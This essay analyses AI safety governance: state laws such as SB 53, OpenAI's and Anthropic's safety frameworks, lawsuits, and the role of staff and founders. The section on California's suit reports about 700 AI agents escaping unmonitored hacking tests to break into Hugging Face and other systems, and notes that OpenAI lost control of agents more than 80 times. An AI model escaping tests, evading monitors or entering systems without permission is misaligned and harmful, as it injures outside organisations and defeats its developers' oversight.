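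The act's weakness is that each developer writes its own promises. The act lists topics that a framework must address but sets no minimum standard for most of them, so a company could comply by promising outside tests "where appropriate". A company can also change an inconvenient promise without any official's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that misses one of its own strict deadlines could thus owe a fine even if it is more careful than a company that promised little and owes nothing.

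This also undermines the comparison with the worked example, in which the law made the rival show the same restraint. SB 53 requires each large developer to follow its own framework, not a common safety standard, so the rival's framework may constrain it very little. If the rival's promises reduce the value of the team's work by 2%, its offer falls from 20 to 19.6, and the staff still have a reason to leave.

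### OpenAI's two safety documents

Critics say OpenAI has already taken advantage of this freedom. Its Preparedness Framework, which predates the reorganisation, is its main policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Not For Private Gain calls the new document "watered-down" and lists promises from the old one that are missing or weaker.

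| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework, according to Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A model with critical capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI research | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such promise |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and tests of its safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging threats, capability thresholds and safeguards | No such responsibility |
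| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

The difference matters because OpenAI risks a fine under SB 53 for breaking the newer document, which it wrote for the statute. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework would not violate that document.

OpenAI could defend having two documents by arguing that a company might reasonably set itself higher goals than it is willing to be fined for missing, and that a law punishing every missed goal would encourage companies to set lower ones. OpenAI has also continued to use the Preparedness Framework. As its model Astra approached critical cyber capability in the summer of 2026, the company paused some training and evaluation, and in August it said it would update the framework.

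But *Not For Private Gain* points out that the update was already late. OpenAI had promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, and the latest version was 17 months old. The framework was supposed to set out safeguards for critical models before one existed, but OpenAI designated Astra critical while those safeguards were still missing. This is strong evidence that a voluntary framework can fall behind when a company is busy, though it doesn't show that OpenAI wrote the second document to escape its promises.

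The narrower document may not protect OpenAI completely. SB 53 requires a framework to cover risks from models used inside the company, so a large gap there could be a violation. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the Preparedness Framework and did not, the state could challenge that statement even though the promise isn't in the narrower document. OpenAI could defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

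### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California relied mainly on much older laws when it sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible, and that its automated monitors had not been running on the hacking tests from which the agents escaped.

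Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about how safely it developed and tested models and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that the unsafe testing was a public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

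SB 53 might have been difficult to apply to the attack on Hugging Face itself. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or the very large harms in its definition of catastrophic risk, and the attack killed nobody. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Bonta could argue that the attack met this test, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute much of that argument. The older laws have no 50-victim threshold like the one in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

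Bonta's suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He has also asked the court to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a judge counted each of those as one violation by the company and one by its foundation, the penalty would be only about $400,000. It could be far higher if the judge instead counted everyone who relied on a misleading statement. The court orders would probably matter more than the penalty, because OpenAI would have to change how it tests models or risk being held in contempt.

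OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. He added that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports on the attack, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious.

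The equal carelessness of other developers would be a poor legal defence, but it would make a threat by staff to leave more credible. An order against OpenAI alone would have the same weakness as a strict charter, because staff who disliked the extra checks could move to a company without them. A ruling that unsafe testing is a public nuisance would also be a warning to OpenAI's competitors. In mid-November, both claims were still allegations, and no court had ruled on either.

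### Suits by nonprofits and other states

Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in the same city. They asked the court to stop the five companies from developing more advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. They also rely on laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, and quote warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could destroy civilisation.

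An order against all five would leave staff with few other places to do the same work, but it is much harder to win. Bonta wants a company to test its models safely, which a judge can imagine ordering, while the nonprofits want a judge to halt much of an industry. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs who use the Unfair Competition Law must generally show that they have lost money or property. The nonprofits' strongest evidence is the executives' own statements, but an executive can believe that AI is dangerous and still think his company should build it.

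Another nonprofit had sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). That month, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, as part of a suit it had filed in June over harm to ChatGPT's users. Judges in several states may therefore have to decide how AI companies should train models, with no common standard to guide them.

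### Could Congress remove the state laws?

A single federal law could preempt, or override, the main parts of all three states' laws on developers, including SB 53. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed such a law.

The technology industry has been trying to get a single federal rulebook for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

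The order does not repeal any state law, since the task force still has to persuade a court. But a lawsuit can put pressure on a state before any ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the commission has no such power (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

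The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In November, Trahan published an outline of a different approach, "floor preemption", under which state laws would survive if they protected people more than the federal law did. She had not released the full text.

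Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That makes a broad federal ban on state AI laws less likely. But a strong federal law would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so states may be regulating AI developers without one for some time.

The worked example supports part of the industry's case, because one national law would cover developers in Utah as well as California, and staff could not escape it by moving to another state. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says the real question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach". Even Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill and opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to *Panelists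 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

If Congress passed a national law requiring real restraint, boards would be in a stronger position than under a few state laws. If it cancelled the state laws and put little in their place, the rival's offer would rise back towards 20. Floor preemption avoids that danger, though courts would have to decide which state laws were "more protective".

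### Industry influence on the rules

Critics can reasonably suspect that companies accept these laws because the laws require little of them. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. New York set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut both by 90% before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Lobbying may have contributed, but New York also wanted to bring its law closer to California's.

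OpenAI supported Illinois's bill while industry trade groups opposed it, according to da Costa in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. This support is poor evidence of OpenAI's motives. OpenAI could easily afford an auditor and might have wanted to look responsible, but a company that sincerely wanted to be careful would also support a law that bound its competitors, because its caution would then put it at less of a disadvantage. A developer's support for rules that would force it to change its practices is better evidence.

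The industry sometimes loses. It lost the Senate vote in 2025, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that a trade group had asked him to veto. Companies can also threaten to leave a state, but that threat is weaker against a law like New York's, which covers models sold in the state, wherever the company is based.

### Can the states find out what happened?

A common rule changes a rival's offer only if the rival expects to obey it. In the worked example, full compliance lowers the offer from 20 to 14. If the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the state will make it comply, the team is worth 17.6 to it on average, so it can still offer more than the 17.5 the staff get by staying. The staff's threat to leave fails only if the rival puts that chance above about 42%.

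California's complaints about OpenAI's answers to its subpoena suggest that states are not yet likely to catch most violations. Reports under SB 53 on critical incidents and the risks of internal use are exempt from public-records requests, so journalists and researchers cannot easily check them. California will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Secrecy is reasonable because a detailed report on a security failure could help the next attacker, but it leaves few officials to notice any problem. SB 53 also protects employees who report violations.

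Illinois's audits should help, because an auditor can compare a company's promises with its internal records. The audit report must address whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, so an auditor would have to give a good report to a company that followed a weak one. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the work again next year. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but their audits are still useful, partly because they can lose their licences. California's register could eventually provide a similar sanction for AI auditors.

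### Rules that arrive after the models

The audit timetable is slow for an industry that releases new models every few months. Illinois's first audits start in 2028, and California's register of auditors opens in 2029. Fiefia criticised a proposal to block state laws for three years by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and the states' own deadlines are also long by that measure.

The thresholds can also become outdated. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53's duties on developers will not apply to it. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a start-up that earned its first $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

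Letting developers write their own frameworks partly solves this problem. A company can add a test for a new danger within days, while a legislature might need a year to require the same test. But the company can drop the test just as fast. A state could keep the flexibility and lose less of the protection by letting developers add safeguards immediately but making them wait for an independent review before removing any. None of the three states requires such a review, so the people who run a company still largely determine how strict its framework remains.

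## Relying on founders and staff

If staff can overrule a company's governing documents, its mission depends on how committed its staff and founders are to it. This gives some grounds for hope, although critics usually raise it as a complaint. Employees who cared enough about safety could protect a mission that their board had stopped defending, using the same power with which OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023.

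### Staff who value restraint

In the worked example, the staff cared only about money. Their shares were worth 17.5 under restraint, so they left for the rival's offer of 20. If they were instead willing to give up 3 in pay to work at a company that shows restraint, staying would be worth 20.5 to them, and they would turn the rival down. Any amount above 2.5 would be enough.

These employees will accept restraint but won't ask for it, because growth would still give them 25. They would prefer restraint only if they valued it at more than the 7.5 it costs them in share value.

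| Value staff place on restraint | Staying under growth | Staying under restraint | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 17.5 | Leave for the rival's 20 if the board orders restraint |
| 3 | 25 | 20.5 | Accept restraint but prefer growth |
| 8 | 25 | 25.5 | Prefer restraint |

Staff who value restraint at 8 still need another employer to go to if the board chooses growth. The rival's offer doesn't help them, because the rival also plans to grow fast. They get 25 by staying, and a careful employer's restraint is worth 8 to them, so that employer must pay more than 17. OpenAI's safety researchers therefore gained some bargaining power once Anthropic could afford to hire them.

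A total of 3 can also be unevenly divided among the staff. Suppose half of them account for all of it and the other half care only about money. Each half owns shares worth 8.75 under restraint and can get 10 from the rival. The half that cares only about money leaves, while the other half stays because 8.75 plus 3 is more than 10. The shares of those who stayed would then lose value, and some of them might leave too.

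Engineers also value restraint less if they think a competitor will release the same model next month. If that belief cut the staff's total from 3 to 2, staying would be worth 19.5 and they would leave. A law that binds every developer could therefore help a careful board by lowering the rival's offer and by giving staff more reason to think their sacrifice will achieve something.

### The resignations of 2020–2021 and 2024

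When Anthropic's founders and Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, OpenAI lost its head of alignment research and the OpenAI Charter's main author within about a year. There is little sign that it became more cautious in response, and Rosie Campbell's testimony suggests that it became more focused on products afterward. The departures had a larger effect outside OpenAI, because they created another employer for people with the same concerns.

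Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Time reported. He moved to Anthropic the same month. Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman, Lilian Weng and Miles Brundage, all senior in research or safety, also left OpenAI that year.

Altman acknowledged Leike's criticism and said the company had "a lot more to do". Later in May, OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member at first, but he left that September and Zico Kolter became chair. The timing suggests that the resignations helped lead to the committee, though the board was also still repairing its reputation after the 2023 crisis. If they did help, they achieved more inside OpenAI than the 2021 departures had, because the committee later requested two delays.

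OpenAI's team on catastrophic risks, however, lost two leaders in less than nine months. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that a Safety Advisory Group now handled safety governance. By April 2025, according to Obsolete, there were reports that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing times and released models without the safety reports it had promised.

Resignations also reduce the influence of the objectors who stay. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers would object to a rushed release, and 20 of them resign in protest. Objectors then fall from 40% of the researchers to 25%, and their next petition will be easier to ignore. Nobody has published such a count for OpenAI, so the actual change there is unknown. But the people who left included several whose job was to raise objections, and the company closed two of the teams where their successors would have worked.

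The industry as a whole may have lost less than OpenAI did when Leike left, since he continued working on safety at Anthropic. But that helps little if the danger comes from OpenAI.

### Pressure from people who stayed

Staff can sometimes change a decision without resigning. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, describes a case from February 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Members of the company's safety team warned Dario Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, but he told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

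Amodei called the delay "painful", but a week is a small sacrifice. The case shows that employees can hold up a release when the chief executive is willing to listen. It is weak evidence about what would have happened if the tests had gone badly and the team had asked for six months.

In July 2026, staff of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", with more than 1,100 signatories at launch. That September, Amodei (2026) linked to the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. Altman promised the same for OpenAI and said that pacing had been a major subject of discussion there in recent weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

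The letter may have contributed to those promises, but the attack on Hugging Face happened in the same month. Amodei said he changed his mind because of the attack and the growing use of AI to build better AI, and he did not cite the letter. The letter could still have made the decision easier by showing him that many employees would welcome it.

The letter is weaker evidence that staff could force a company to slow down. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, by thezvi's reading of its filing. Even if every original signatory had worked there, they would have made up about 21% of its staff, whereas at least 91% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter of November 2023. Signing a letter about the whole industry is also a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a job. But signatories who keep their jobs can press their employers again.

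One Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned that September. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that he warned the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Coxon had joined earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. According to *The State of AI*, he told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

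Amodei's essay appeared days later. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits Coxon's resignation with making worries about AI safety mainstream. If so, Coxon had more influence on the public by leaving than a new employee could expect to have inside the company, but Anthropic now employs one fewer person who shares his views.

### What allows staff to speak

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, refused to sign even though he believed he would lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth, a sacrifice few people would make.

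After journalists published the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. It dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless both sides had made the promise. The change reduced the financial risk of criticizing the company. The twelve former employees who supported Musk's lawsuit in 2025 might have hesitated if their savings had still been at stake.

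California's SB 53 protects some current employees. It forbids developers to punish them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and it bans contracts that would prevent such reports. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports it receives with their officers and directors every quarter.

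SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester who learned that her company had promised three weeks of outside testing but allowed only one could report it under SB 53. A salesman who overheard the same thing would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. Both laws protect reports to officials and managers, but not interviews with journalists. A general fear that the industry is moving too fast, such as Coxon's, would probably not count as a specific danger under SB 53.

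A federal law could extend such protection to other states. Anthropic included whistleblower protections in a proposed national framework, according to The Decoder.

Pay also affects what people will say. In the worked example, staff with ordinary shares must value restraint at more than 7.5 before they prefer it. If the company pays them 21 whether it chooses growth or restraint, as under the fixed-pay and bonus-share schemes, any value above zero is enough. A company that wanted its staff to protect the mission could therefore achieve a lot by changing how it pays them, even if it hired the same people.

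### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its founders' best-known promise about safety. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be. A model at the third level could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use a biological weapon. Under the rules in force in 2025, as Infobae describes them, Anthropic had to add stronger safeguards for such a model. If it could not do so at once, it had to take temporary measures, such as weakening the model or postponing its release. Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

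Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, reports that the company instead promised regular risk reports, outside expert review in certain cases, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals that it called ambitious but nonbinding. The company also turned some of its safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

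Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company developed this argument in a paper that June, saying that a slowdown would probably be good if it gave everyone more time, but "could leave everyone less safe" if it only let the least cautious developers catch up (quoted in Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO*). Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

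Critics thought Anthropic gave up its promise just as keeping it became expensive. The company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the month it removed the pledge. The blog Tech Trenches titled a post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. It later described the conditional offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse.

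Kaplan's argument is serious, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* itself calls the company's defence substantive. If a rival is a week behind, a pause achieves little. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge, and anyone could have foreseen that they might move quickly. A promise to stop is useful mainly when a company has much to lose by stopping, so a company that withdraws it because of competition has shown that the promise was always conditional. Anthropic did at least change the text openly, which is better than leaving the pledge in place and ignoring it.

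A wider study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), had already found such policies weak. It scored those of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The study assessed only the written policies, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly.

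Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies judge their own risks relative to their competitors', and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry. Kaplan's reasoning has the same weakness, because if every developer drops a safeguard on the grounds that others might, they can all end up less careful than any of them wanted to be.

The withdrawal probably carried little legal risk. thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Like OpenAI, it can therefore treat one document as its real safety policy and another as its promise to the state. The withdrawal changed the pause from something Anthropic required of itself to something its leaders may choose, and the public could not have sued over it before or after the change.

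### Slowing down alone

When it went public, Anthropic warned investors in its filing that safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a long delay could be very expensive. Thezvi concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. He added that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

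Yet on 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a delay that did not depend on anyone else. It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the delay "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic will also wait two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable.

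Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original date and will not see the training begin. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and when that work is good enough. But the post notes that the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. It is much harder to know whether the company would have been ready to start in November anyway.

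Embedded evaluators could answer part of that question. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders could not otherwise learn such facts, and this one also shows how far Anthropic is from slowing down. Thezvi doubts that evaluators are getting the full access developers promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

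Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Funds that track a stock index had to buy them that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Still, the shares that staff owned did not lose value, so staff had no financial reason to revolt. A delay that cut the share price by 30% would be a much better test of their commitment.

### The case for trusting them

A company known for caution can attract cautious people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then "become much more interested" in it. If he is right, selective hiring makes the staff as a whole value restraint more and also puts pressure on rivals. He has an interest in telling this story, and candidates have an interest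 in praising the employer they want to join, so evidence from the companies they turned down would be better.

Reputation gives leaders another reason to keep their word. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists Amodei's reputation among its risk factors. A chief executive who has spent years warning about AI would look foolish if he rushed out a model that caused a disaster. This works best for failures the public can see, since shortening a test may never damage anyone's reputation if no harm results.

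Trust is also hard to avoid where rules are vague. No rule could have specified in advance how Amodei should respond to an uncertain warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A reluctant executive could have pointed out that nobody had proved the model dangerous. OpenAI Group's safety-only clause and Anthropic's three-way balance leave similar room for judgement.

The founders have made some choices that cost money. Anthropic told investors that it had chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety, and it restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities. All seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, according to The Straits Times. Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it".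 That is one reporter's impression, but it fits their public warnings about AI, which began long before Anthropic had a product to sell.

### The case against

The founders will still be extremely rich if Anthropic grows. Each has pledged all but a fifth of their shares to charity, and that fifth was worth about $4 billion at the offer price. A safety decision that cut the share price by 30% would cost each founder about $1.2 billion, and the charities about $4.8 billion per founder. Founders who sell too many shares can also lose their place in the company that controls their special voting share. That rule stops founders from keeping their power after cashing out, but it also keeps their fortunes tied to the share price.

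A founder whose company is in the lead has a further conflict of interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A limit on every company's progress might suit the leader well. Karpf concludes that people should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop giving him so much power.

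Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely. Thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice in time. The people who would have to decide that AI cannot be built safely have spent years building the company on the opposite belief and would lose most of their wealth by changing their minds, so they could fail to act on the promise without lying.

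Motives are hard to check from outside, because a sincere founder and a cynical one would both have published the essays, accepted evaluators and announced a delay that investors tolerated. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of misleading people and of lobbying to weaken regulation. It suggests employees should demand much stronger governance or reconsider their work. That advice makes sense even for staff who reject the accusations, because a check that would stop a bad founder would do little harm to a good one.

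Sincerity may not be enough. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried about AI but argues that their work makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it. Good judgement would also not help much if staff had no time to use it, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's admission that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

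People also leave, so trust in particular people lasts only while they stay in charge, whereas a charter can outlast those who wrote it. Seven people founded Anthropic, and nearly all of its 5,300 employees joined later, many when it was already famous and valuable. They may care about safety as much as the founders do, but nobody has measured whether they do. The rules for the founders' voting share also allow for successors, who could inherit a founder's vote without sharing the founder's views.

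### Should AI companies govern themselves?

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, argued in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies should not be left to govern themselves. They praised companies' sincere efforts but wrote that without outside oversight, self-regulation "will end up unenforceable", especially "under the pressure of immense profit incentives", as Time quotes them. They wanted governments to take an active role. Both had an interest in blaming the system for their board's defeat, but few people had more direct experience of its limits.

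Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the crisis, replied in the same magazine. They cited a review by an outside law firm, which found that concerns about product safety had not led the board to dismiss Altman. They dispute what happened in 2023 but do not answer the general argument, since a board that fails to remove a chief executive it distrusts has failed whatever its reasons for wanting him gone.

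A better reply is that governments may not provide the oversight. Alberto reports that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support for Amodei's proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". For now, a company's own leaders may be the only people able and willing to delay a dangerous model. Even under a good law, regulators would need the company's staff, because an official who receives redacted documents may learn what happened only if an employee reports it.

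This is a good argument for hiring careful people and protecting those who speak up, but it does not show that companies should be free of outside control. Amodei does not claim otherwise. In the passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He has asked Congress for mandatory testing and limits on how fast developers can advance. These rules would also bind whoever runs Anthropic after him.
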